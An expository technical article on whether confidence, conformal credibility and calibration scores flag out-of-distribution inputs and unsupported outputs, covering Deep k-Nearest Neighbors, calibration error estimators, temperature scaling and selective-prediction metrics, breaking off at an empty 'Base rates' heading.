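# Testing whether confidence and credibility scores flag out-of-distribution inputs and unsupported outputs

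## What a credibility score is and why it is hard to check

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning system attaches to an output, and it should be higher when the output is more trustworthy. People use these scores to decide which outputs to act on and which to check or discard. A score matters most when the training data contained nothing relevant to the case, but the most common scores can stay high even then.

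The problem is easiest to see in a classifier, a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Developers build a classifier from training data (examples with known labels) by adjusting its numerical parameters until its labels mostly match the known ones. The finished classifier labels every input in the right format, so one built for cats and dogs labels a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog". Papernot and Frosst note in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that developers deploy such models with few checks on the inputs, and so in effect expect a correct label for anything in the right format.

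Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass an input through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the input's representation at that layer. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and bird become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest of these numbers is the softmax confidence, and many people read it as the probability that the predicted label is right.

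Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 produce the same probabilities as logits of 4, 1 and 0, so softmax discards anything the overall level of the logits might reveal about a poor match. The probabilities of the available labels always sum to 1, which leaves nothing for "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can mislead. A network trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate them, and an airplane that shares some of those features can get a confident label although it looks like neither animal. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) points to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Networks often give these images more softmax confidence in the wrong label than they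 gave the originals in the right one. Low softmax confidence is also ambiguous, because two labels may tie either when the training data contained nothing similar or when the image itself is unclear.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. Researchers distinguish two kinds of shift. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, for instance when photographs become noisy or are replaced by cartoons. New-class shift, which Li and colleagues call semantic shift, introduces classes that are absent from the training data, so no available label is correct.

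*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates different kinds of unfamiliar input with a classifier that separates apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is a covariate shift, because "ape" is still the correct label. A meerkat is a new class, though still an animal, and a photograph of a house number is a new class from a different setting. Every possible output is wrong for the meerkat and the house number, so a good score should always be low for them. The output for the unfamiliar ape may well be right, in which case a low score would lead to a correct answer being rejected. Most research on detecting OOD inputs focuses on new classes, though some also counts covariate shift, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

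An output is unsupported if the training data holds no evidence relevant to it, whether or not the output is true. For example, a language model can answer an ordinary-sounding question about a person whose name appears nowhere in its training text, and the answer may be correct by luck. Papernot and Frosst use a medical example to explain why it is useful to know about support. A doctor who can see which past records lie behind a model's diagnosis has grounds for accepting or doubting it, and doesn't have to choose between trusting the model blindly and ignoring it.

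### Conformal credibility and conformal confidence

*Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999) proposed a pair of scores that distinguish which label fits best from whether any label fits at all, a distinction softmax does not make. The method is an early form of conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that evaluate a new example by ranking it against earlier ones.

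The ranking needs a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly an input with a proposed label fits earlier labelled examples. For each possible label, the procedure computes the new input's nonconformity score and then finds the share of examples that score at least as high. This share is the label's p-value, so a p-value of 0.02 means that 2% of the examples fit their own labels as badly or worse. The procedure predicts the label with the largest p-value. Conformal credibility is that largest p-value, and conformal confidence is one minus the second-largest.

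High conformal confidence means that the other labels fit the input badly, and low credibility means that the predicted label does too. Both can occur at once because p-values, unlike softmax outputs, need not sum to one, so they can all be low. Saunders and colleagues give an example in which the right label has a p-value of 1 and the wrong label has a p-value of 0.05, which gives 95% confidence and 100% credibility. If the right label's p-value drops to 0.3, confidence is still 95% but credibility is only 30%, because the input fits neither label well. They suggested rejecting predictions with low credibility and using a higher threshold where mistakes are more serious.

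Saunders and colleagues tested the idea by classifying handwritten digits from US mail as 8s or other digits. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, and they used the weights it assigns to individual examples as nonconformity scores. After training on 500 digits, it misclassified 3 of 100 test digits. Conformal confidence for the three errors was 95%, 96% and 99%, while credibility was 4.6%, 4.5% and 0.8%. Three errors are a very small sample. Saunders and colleagues also gave no credibility values for the 97 correct predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those a 5% threshold would have rejected along with the three errors.

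*Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) gives a later example with the same kind of data, in which the system read a handwritten 6 as a 4. The label 4 had the highest p-value, 1.43%, and 2 had the next highest, 1.07%, so the credibility was 1.43% and the confidence was 98.93%. The true label had a p-value of 0.38%. Gammerman and Vovk interpret low credibility as a sign that something is wrong, perhaps that the input does not represent the training set, as when someone shows a letter to a digit reader. A digit in odd handwriting also produces low credibility. Their rule of thumb is to trust a prediction if confidence is close to 100% and credibility is not below about 5%.

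### The Deep k-Nearest Neighbors algorithm

Saunders and colleagues retrained their classifier for every new input and every candidate label, which would take far too much computation with a neural network. A later variant needs less computation because it trains the classifier once and sets aside a calibration set of labelled examples used only for ranking. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace this variant to work from 2002. Papernot and McDaniel built on it with Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), an algorithm that works on top of a trained network without changing its parameters.

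1. Run all the training examples through the network and store each one's representation at every layer, together with its label.
2. Run the new input through the network. At each layer, find the *k* training examples whose representations lie closest to the new input's, and note their labels.
3. For each candidate label, count the neighbours, over all layers together, that carry some other label. This count is the nonconformity score. It is 0 when every neighbour agrees with the candidate label, and *k* times the number of layers when none does.
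4. Compute the same count for each calibration example, using its true label. This step needs doing only once.
5. For each candidate label, divide the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new input's score by the size of the calibration set. The result is the label's p-value.
6. Return the label with the largest p-value, that p-value as the credibility, and one minus the second-largest p-value as the confidence.

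Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 or 850 calibration examples, depending on the dataset. DkNN's label can differ from the network's, typically where the network was wrong or uncertain.

The search covers every layer because Papernot and McDaniel think a misclassified image starts out in its correct class, since the image itself is the first representation, and ends up near images of another class in the last layer. The labels of its neighbours change somewhere in between, and the count reflects this disagreement. If the training data supports an image well, its neighbours should have the same label in every layer.

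In the experiments, conformal confidence was high on a large majority of inputs, so credibility was the score that varied. On unfamiliar images, credibility averaged well below softmax confidence.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two layers and the labels cat, dog and bird, and *k* is 5, so each input has five neighbours in each layer and ten in total. Ten calibration images have nonconformity scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Input A has nine neighbours labelled cat, one labelled dog and none labelled bird. Input B has five labelled cat, three labelled dog and two labelled bird.

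| Input | Candidate label | Disagreeing neighbours | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | cat | 1 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 |
| A | dog | 9 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| A | bird | 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| B | cat | 5 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
| B | dog | 7 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| B | bird | 8 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

DkNN labels both inputs "cat". Both have a conformal confidence of 1.0 because no calibration image fits its own label as badly as either input would fit "dog" or "bird". But A has a credibility of 0.7 and B only 0.1, because seven of the ten calibration images had at least as much disagreement among their neighbours as A, and only one had at least as much as B. These values are ranks, so a credibility of 0.7 means that A is ordinary compared with the calibration images, not that it has a 70% probability of being a cat.

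The exact form of the conformal p-value, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use, adds one to both the count and the total, so that the ranking includes the new example. The mathematical guarantee of conformal prediction depends on this form. With it, A's credibility is 8/11 (0.73), B's is 2/11 (0.18), and both confidences are 10/11 (0.91). With 750 calibration examples, the correction makes little difference.

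The formula also uses only the labels of the nearest neighbours and ignores how near they are. Every input has nearest neighbours, even a photograph of an airplane, and if all ten are cats, the nonconformity score is 0 and the credibility is 1.0. DkNN can therefore flag an unfamiliar input only if its neighbours' labels differ, and experiments are needed to find out whether they usually do.

### Two substitutes for the right answer

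Credibility scores are hard to test because datasets record each image's correct label but not a correct credibility score to compare against. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge this and add that some ordinary images are ambiguous, so 100% would be the wrong target for them.

A related quantity, regret, does have a precise definition. It is the extra error that a model makes on an input compared with the best possible predictor. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that nobody can compute regret from a dataset with a single label per image, because the calculation requires the true probability of every label. They used datasets in which many people had labelled each image, such as CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and treated each label's share of the votes as its true probability. This is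 a partial remedy, because most datasets have no such votes and regret is still not the same as missing support. A model that guesses right without evidence can have low regret.

Testers therefore use two substitutes, correctness and unfamiliarity. In the correctness test, a good score should be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. In the unfamiliarity test, the tester mixes ordinary inputs with inputs from a deliberately different source, and a good score should be lower for the inputs from the different source. Jaeger and colleagues call the yes-or-no labels used in these tests the failure label and the outlier label. According to *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty methods, the unfamiliarity test has become standard, on the reasoning that an input from a source absent from training is the clearest case of ignorance.

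In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues show that the substitutes can conflict in both directions. They ran a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then on brightened versions of the test images. The network labeled one photograph of a cat correctly even at the strongest brightening, so its score should be low by the unfamiliarity test but high by the correctness test. It misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog, whose score should be high by the unfamiliarity test but low by the correctness test. Neither kind of case was rare. The network misclassified 6.3% of the original images, and it still classified 80.4% correctly after moderate brightening.

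The handwritten 6 that Gammerman and Vovk's system read as a 4 is a similar case to the frog. Its credibility was 1.43%. That low score is a success in a test for errors, but a false alarm in a test for out-of-distribution inputs, because the 6 came from the same mail data as the training digits.

Each substitute also has its own weakness. Testers have to decide which inputs count as unfamiliar, and Guérin and colleagues found no principled brightness level at which an image stops belonging to the training source. Accuracy keeps declining, to 55.2% and then 37.9% at the next two levels. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) makes the more general point that the way testers construct OOD examples shapes the task. Correctness leaves less room for such choices, but it treats lucky guesses as supported outputs. If two labels are equally common, a classifier will be right about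 half the time on inputs where it can only guess. The correctness test then counts a low score on each lucky guess as a mistake, even though the output had no support.

Results need interpretation even when the inputs are plainly foreign. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. Some garments received low uncertainty, and some digits received high uncertainty. The confidently labelled garments are failures of the score on either test, but the uncertain digits may not be, because an illegible digit deserves a low score even though it isn't foreign. Li and colleagues stress that doubt about which known label applies is different from doubt about whether the input belongs to the training source.

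The choice of test can decide which method looks best. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H in several ways. The ranking by regret had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by losses on accepted outputs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Its correlation with rankings by OOD detection was 0.18 when the foreign images resembled the training images and 0.04 when they were very different. On a dataset of faces with estimated ages, these last two correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, so how much the rankings disagree depends on the data.

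For new-class shift, Jaeger and colleagues propose dropping the misclassified familiar images from the test. The remaining errors are then exactly the outputs for new-class images, so a score that separates right from wrong outputs also separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Under covariate shift, a model can still classify an unfamiliar image correctly, so the tester has to decide whether the score should track correctness or unfamiliarity.

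## Measuring calibration

Researchers use "well calibrated" to describe three different properties of a confidence score. Papernot and McDaniel use it in one place to mean that accuracy rises in step with credibility, and in another to mean that credibility is low when the training data doesn't support the prediction. Work on conformal prediction uses it for a third property, which concerns p-values. A score can have any one of these properties without the others.

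### Three meanings of "well calibrated"

In the usual sense, a classifier is calibrated if 80% of the outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other value. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every *p* between 0 and 1. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) traces the idea to weather forecasting. In its medical example, about 70% of the patients to whom a system assigns a 70% probability of disease should have it.

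For conformal methods, good calibration can instead mean that the p-values of the true labels are spread evenly on ordinary data. If a new input comes from the same source as the *n* calibration examples and nonconformity scores never tie, the score of the new input with its true label is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. Its p-value is therefore equally likely to be 1/(*n* + 1), 2/(*n* + 1) and so on up to 1. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) includes a proof. P-values are called valid if, for any threshold *t*, the probability that a p-value is at or below *t* is at most *t*. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that validity for conformal p-values holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce too many low values.

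The remaining meaning is the one that matters most for unfamiliar inputs: scores are low on unsupported outputs.

Valid p-values conflict with the usual meaning of calibration. Suppose a conformal classifier labels 990 of 1,000 ordinary inputs correctly. If its p-values are evenly spread, the true label has a p-value of 0.1 or less on about 100 inputs. The classifier makes only 10 errors, so it labels at least 90 of those 100 correctly, and when it is correct, the credibility equals the true label's p-value. Outputs with a credibility of 0.1 or less are therefore at least 90% accurate, whereas outputs with a calibrated probability in that range would be at most 10% accurate. Low credibility on some ordinary inputs is expected, because some must rank near the bottom even when the classifier handles nearly all of them well.

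DkNN's nonconformity scores are whole numbers that often tie, which weakens this effect because fewer than a tenth of ordinary inputs may then have p-values of 0.1 or less. Papernot and McDaniel still found that credibility matched accuracy less closely than softmax confidence did. This isn't a defect, because credibility is a rank and doesn't need to match accuracy.

Valid p-values can also fail to reveal missing support. If the nonconformity score were a random number unrelated to the input, the p-values would be evenly spread both on ordinary inputs and on out-of-distribution ones, such as photographs of airplanes.

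When every output is wrong, as under new-class shift, the calibrated confidence is zero, so calibrated probabilities also give unsupported outputs low scores. When some unsupported guesses are correct, calibrated scores can be higher. For example, a blind guess between two equally common labels has a calibrated confidence of 0.5.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Two outputs rarely have the same confidence, so testers group outputs with similar confidence into bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure in which the tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into *M* equal intervals and computes two numbers for each bin *B*: acc(*B*), the share of its outputs that are correct, and conf(*B*), their average confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the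 diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The basic diagram doesn't show how many outputs each bin holds, so a bin with three outputs looks as important as one with 3,000.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (|*B*| / *n*) × |acc(*B*) − conf(*B*)|

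The sum runs over the bins, |*B*| is the number of outputs in a bin, and *n* is the total number of outputs. Suppose 60 of 100 outputs fall into a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 40 fall into a bin with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) also reports mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model.

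A score can have a low ECE and still be useless for flagging errors. If a model gives every output a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, all its outputs fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the ECE is zero. But the score can't separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, because any threshold accepts either all the outputs or none of them.

### Brier score and log loss

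Two other measures do register the difference between a constant score and an informative one. Let *c* be the confidence in an output, and let *z* be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over *n* outputs, the measures are:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*c* − *z*)²

Log loss = −(1/*n*) Σ [*z* ln *c* + (1 − *z*) ln(1 − *c*)]

The Brier score and log loss can be calculated from only the confidence in the chosen output or from the probabilities of all the labels. Lower is better for both measures. Lehmann and colleagues use all the labels. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over the labels and ranges from 0 to 2, and their log loss is the average negative logarithm of the true label's probability. The two versions of each measure give different numbers, so a tester has to state which one a result refers to.

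Both measures are proper scoring rules, so reporting the true probability as the confidence gives the best expected score. If an output has an 80% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.8 gives an expected Brier score of 0.16, and a confidence of 0.9 gives a worse 0.17.

Like the constant model, a second model is right on 800 of 1,000 inputs. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 800 outputs, of which 760 are right, and 0.2 to the other 200, of which 40 are right.

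| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence always 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Confidence 0.95 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *V-ECE* that the expected value of a proper scoring rule is the sum of a calibration error and the uncertainty that remains once the score is known. Both models have a calibration error of zero, so the whole difference between them comes from the remaining uncertainty. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' outputs, uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures because ECE alone could make a constant score look strong.

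A good Brier score can reflect accuracy alone. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.16, while one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.9 scores 0.09. The second score is better, but neither model's confidence helps in choosing which outputs to check. The Brier score and log loss also treat confident mistakes differently. A wrong output with a confidence of 0.999 adds about 1 to the Brier sum and 6.9 to the log-loss sum, so a few such errors can dominate the log loss. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) reports ECE and the Brier score together with a measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

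All these formulas treat the score as a probability of being correct. Conformal credibility is a rank, so the formulas penalize it even when it is valid.

### How bins and sample size distort ECE

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a bin contains 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.62, of which 78 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.78, of which 62 are right. Each confidence is off by 16 points, but the bin's average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

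Narrow bins make the ECE estimate too high, because they hold fewer outputs and the accuracy measured on a small group differs from its true value by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every output in a bin a confidence of 0.8, the average gap between confidence and measured accuracy is 0.32 for a bin with one output, about 0.10 with ten, 0.03 with 100 and 0.01 with 1,000. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so errors above and below zero don't cancel across bins.

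Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out the trade-off for models that predict a number by giving a probability for every range of values. Such a model is calibrated if the true values fall evenly across the percentiles of its predictions, much like valid p-values. In his example, the density of these percentiles rises above and falls below the even level 50 times across the range, and the true error is 0.127. With 50 bins, each bin would cover exactly one rise and fall, so the measured error would be zero. With 5,000 test cases, the tester can use at most 303 bins and still keep the sum of the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed error at or below 0.1.

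Detecting a calibration error is easier than estimating its size, so estimation calls for coarser bins than detection does. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) used simulated data with a known calibration error and found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number grows as the cube root of the sample size. The bound on the estimate's bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

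Papers also use different bins to compute ECE. Lehmann and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Zollo and colleagues use 12 bins with equal numbers of outputs. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) warns that the choice of bins can change the ECE value, so values from different papers may not be comparable even for the same model.

### What newer estimators repair

Chatterjee and Barber show that no estimator can entirely remove bias in measuring squared ECE, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model's confidences fill some interval around a value *c*, then for every estimator there is a source of data on which the estimator's average result is off by at least *c*(1 − *c*)/2, however large the sample. For *c* = 0.5 that is 0.125. This happens because confidences rarely repeat, so a tester must estimate the accuracy at one value from outputs with nearby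 values. Without further assumptions, the accuracy at those nearby values could be completely different.

Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, which needs no bins. The tester sorts the outputs by confidence, multiplies each output's error (*z* − *c*), its outcome minus its confidence, by the next output's error, and averages the products. If the model is calibrated, chance errors in neighbouring outcomes are independent and the products average out to zero. If the model is overconfident in some region, neighbouring errors there tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds squared ECE, and with at least four outputs it is zero only for a calibrated model. It can still be far below squared ECE when accuracy rises and falls rapidly as confidence changes.

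V-ECE, the estimator from Berta and colleagues, measures calibration error by how much correcting the model's confidences reduces a suitable loss. The tester fits the correction on four fifths of the data, measures the reduction on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. If the model is already calibrated, no correction can reduce the expected loss. An imperfect correction removes only part of the error, so the expected result is a lower bound on the calibration error.

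Berta and colleagues compared estimators on 176 two-class classifiers, using artificial labels for which they knew the true calibration error. Most estimators that fitted and evaluated their correction on the same data, as binned ECE does, overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials. Variants of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%. The median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true error for ordinary ECE, but 37% for the squared version. A low V-ECE estimate is therefore weak evidence of good calibration. To show that the error is small, a tester needs an upper bound, which *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* provides for classifiers whose accuracy doesn't fluctuate too much with confidence.

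Another flaw of ECE, even with unlimited data, is that tiny changes in confidence can alter it drastically. Suppose a model is always right on half its inputs and always wrong on the other half, and its confidence is 0.5 throughout. Its ECE is zero. If its confidence falls to 0.499 on the inputs it gets right and rises to 0.501 on those it gets wrong, the true ECE jumps to 0.501. A binned estimate is also 0.501 if a bin boundary lies at 0.5, but zero if both values share a bin.

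The distance from calibration avoids this jump. It is the smallest average change in the confidences that would make the model perfectly calibrated, which is at most 0.001 in the example. The exact distance depends on the inputs as well as the confidences and outcomes, and *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) describes it as impractical to use directly. A common substitute is the smooth calibration error, which *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) defines as the largest possible average of *w*(*c*) × (*c* − *z*), where *w* is a weighting function that can change by no more than the confidence does. In the example, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by only 0.002, so the smooth error is about 0.0005. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) shows that the smooth error approximates the true distance and can be computed efficiently.

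These methods measure calibration more reliably, but none of them penalizes the model that gives every input a score of 0.8. That model is calibrated, so its squared ECE and its distance from calibration are both zero.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the best-known way to improve calibration after training. Guo and colleagues introduced it for this purpose in 2017, when they found that neural networks of the time were often overconfident. The method divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax. With *T* = 2, logits of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the softmax confidence falls from 0.936 to 0.736. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predicted label doesn't change.

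Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples outside the training set. Applying this temperature to a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. But Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used to choose the temperature come from the same source as the test data.

The improvement may not last when the inputs shift. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large-scale comparison of calibration under shift. According to Lehmann and colleagues' summary, it found that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate shifts. In their own experiments on satellite images, Lehmann and colleagues chose temperatures on 400 clear images per dataset and then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or blur. Under the heaviest clouds,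 average accuracy fell from 84% to 15% and nearly all 16 models became overconfident, which temperature scaling could not correct. A more complex method roughly halved the ECE under severe clouds but tripled it on clear images.

The effect of temperature scaling under shift also depends on whether the model starts out overconfident or underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image classifiers were underconfident on ordinary photographs. For one of them, ConvNeXt, temperature scaling reduced the ECE on these photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. For another, EVA, it increased the ECE on heavily corrupted photographs by 0.034. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offsets some of a model's initial underconfidence. A temperature chosen on ordinary photographs removes that underconfidence, so corruption is then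 more likely to make the model overconfident. Older models such as ResNet benefited more consistently under shift because they start out overconfident, and lowering their confidence helps on both kinds of photograph.

### Calibration within groups

A single expected calibration error (ECE) for a mixed test set can be low even when the model gets every unfamiliar input wrong. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on each of 900 ordinary inputs and 100 unfamiliar ones. If it gets all the ordinary inputs right and all the unfamiliar ones wrong, its overall accuracy is also 0.9, so the ECE is zero.

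| Group | Inputs | Correct | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 900 | 882 | 90% | 98% | −8 points |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 18 | 90% | 18% | +72 points |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The ECE is zero because all the outputs fall in one bin, where many small errors in one direction exactly offset a few large errors in the other. The ECE also depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which the tester chooses. If half the inputs were unfamiliar, accuracy would be 58% and the ECE 0.32, even though the model's behavior on each input would be the same.

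Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary data would worsen this model's calibration on unfamiliar inputs. It would raise the confidence from 0.9 to 0.98 to match the accuracy on ordinary inputs, which would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar inputs from 72 to 80 points. Any other correction that uses only the score would also treat the two groups alike, since their scores are identical.

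Testers should therefore report calibration separately for ordinary inputs and for each kind of shift. In the example, a model calibrated on both groups would have an average confidence of 0.98 on ordinary inputs and 0.18 on unfamiliar ones, which is possible only if its scores differ enough to separate the two groups. Good calibration on ordinary inputs does not guarantee good calibration under shift. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 models by ECE on clear images and again under moderate clouds, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07. The groups should also be of similar size, or the estimator should correct for sample size, because binned ECE tends to be higher in small groups even when calibration is equally good.

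For new-class inputs, every output is wrong, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. Neither the choice of bins nor the upward bias from small samples affects it.

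## Measuring how well a score rejects bad outputs

A well-calibrated score may still fail to separate good outputs from bad ones, so testers measure separation as well. In many of these measures, the system declines to answer when the score is low, and the tester counts the errors among the remaining answers.

### Coverage and selective risk

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, sometimes by passing the case to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of them wrong has 80% coverage and 5% selective risk. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold.

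The idea goes back to Chi-Keung Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Chow assigned a penalty to wrong answers and a smaller penalty to rejections, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a rejection, then an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the system should abstain whenever *p* is below 0.9. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate under the best rule.

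Chow's rule needs true probabilities and known costs. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) reports that El-Yaniv and Wiener found the cost approach unsuitable because the cost of a rejection is often hard to quantify, and that they studied the trade-off between risk and coverage instead. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought the risk-coverage approach to deep networks. It gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where the cost of abstaining would be hard to quantify.

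Their method takes a maximum error rate from the user and searches labelled examples for the lowest threshold that will, with high probability, keep the error rate under that maximum. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a network that classified 93.5% of the validation images correctly. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. With a target of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the check images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 3%, it answered 89.7% and got 2.61% wrong.

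*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes maximizing coverage at a fixed risk from minimizing risk at a fixed coverage. Fixing the coverage makes sense when reviewers have time for only a certain number of cases.

### Why recalibration changes little

The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order in which the scores rank the outputs. For example, squaring every confidence score turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.8 into 0.64. This can ruin the calibration, but it keeps the outputs in the same order. A threshold of 0.81 on the new scores accepts exactly the outputs that a threshold of 0.9 accepted before, so the curve doesn't change. These measures therefore suit conformal credibility as well as softmax confidence.

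*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that accepts all its correct outputs before any wrong one. An ideal system with 90% accuracy makes no errors until its coverage passes 90%. Real systems fall short partly because they rank outputs badly, and calibration that preserves the ranking cannot fix this. Rabanser and Papernot also note that earlier studies disagree about calibration. Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that it can make abstention worse, while Galil and colleagues found in 2023 that temperature scaling can improve abstention.

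Both results are possible because, with three or more labels, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher softmax confidence. For example, at a temperature of 1, an input with logits of 1, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.73, and an input with logits of 1.8, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.75. At a temperature of 2, their confidences are 0.62 and 0.55, so the order reverses. The second input has two competing labels instead of one, and raising the temperature increases the probability of both. With only two labels, the order can't change because confidence depends on a single difference between logits.

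### Failure AUROC, OOD AUROC and FPR95

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of good cases that the system accepts (the true-positive rate) against the share of bad cases that it accepts (the false-positive rate) at each threshold. Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. OOD AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counted the same way. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5.

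The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, measures performance at a single threshold. The tester sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, then measures the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. A lower share is better. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls FPR95 and AUROC the two core metrics of OOD detection.

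Two detectors can have the same AUROC but very different FPR95. Suppose detector A scores 90% of OOD inputs below every ordinary input and the other 10% above every ordinary input, while detector B scores all OOD inputs just above the lowest-scoring 10% of ordinary inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, FPR95 is 10% for A and 100% for B. FPR95 also depends on which group the tester treats as positive. If OOD inputs are positive, the threshold must catch 95% of them, so A has to reject every ordinary input and B only 10% of them. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

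Failure AUROC does not measure how many errors the model makes. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method can therefore score higher by making its model worse. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs and its score has a failure AUROC of 0.70. A new training method causes 100 more errors, all on inputs that get very low scores. Those errors are easy to detect, so failure AUROC rises to about 0.85 even though accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

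### Base rates

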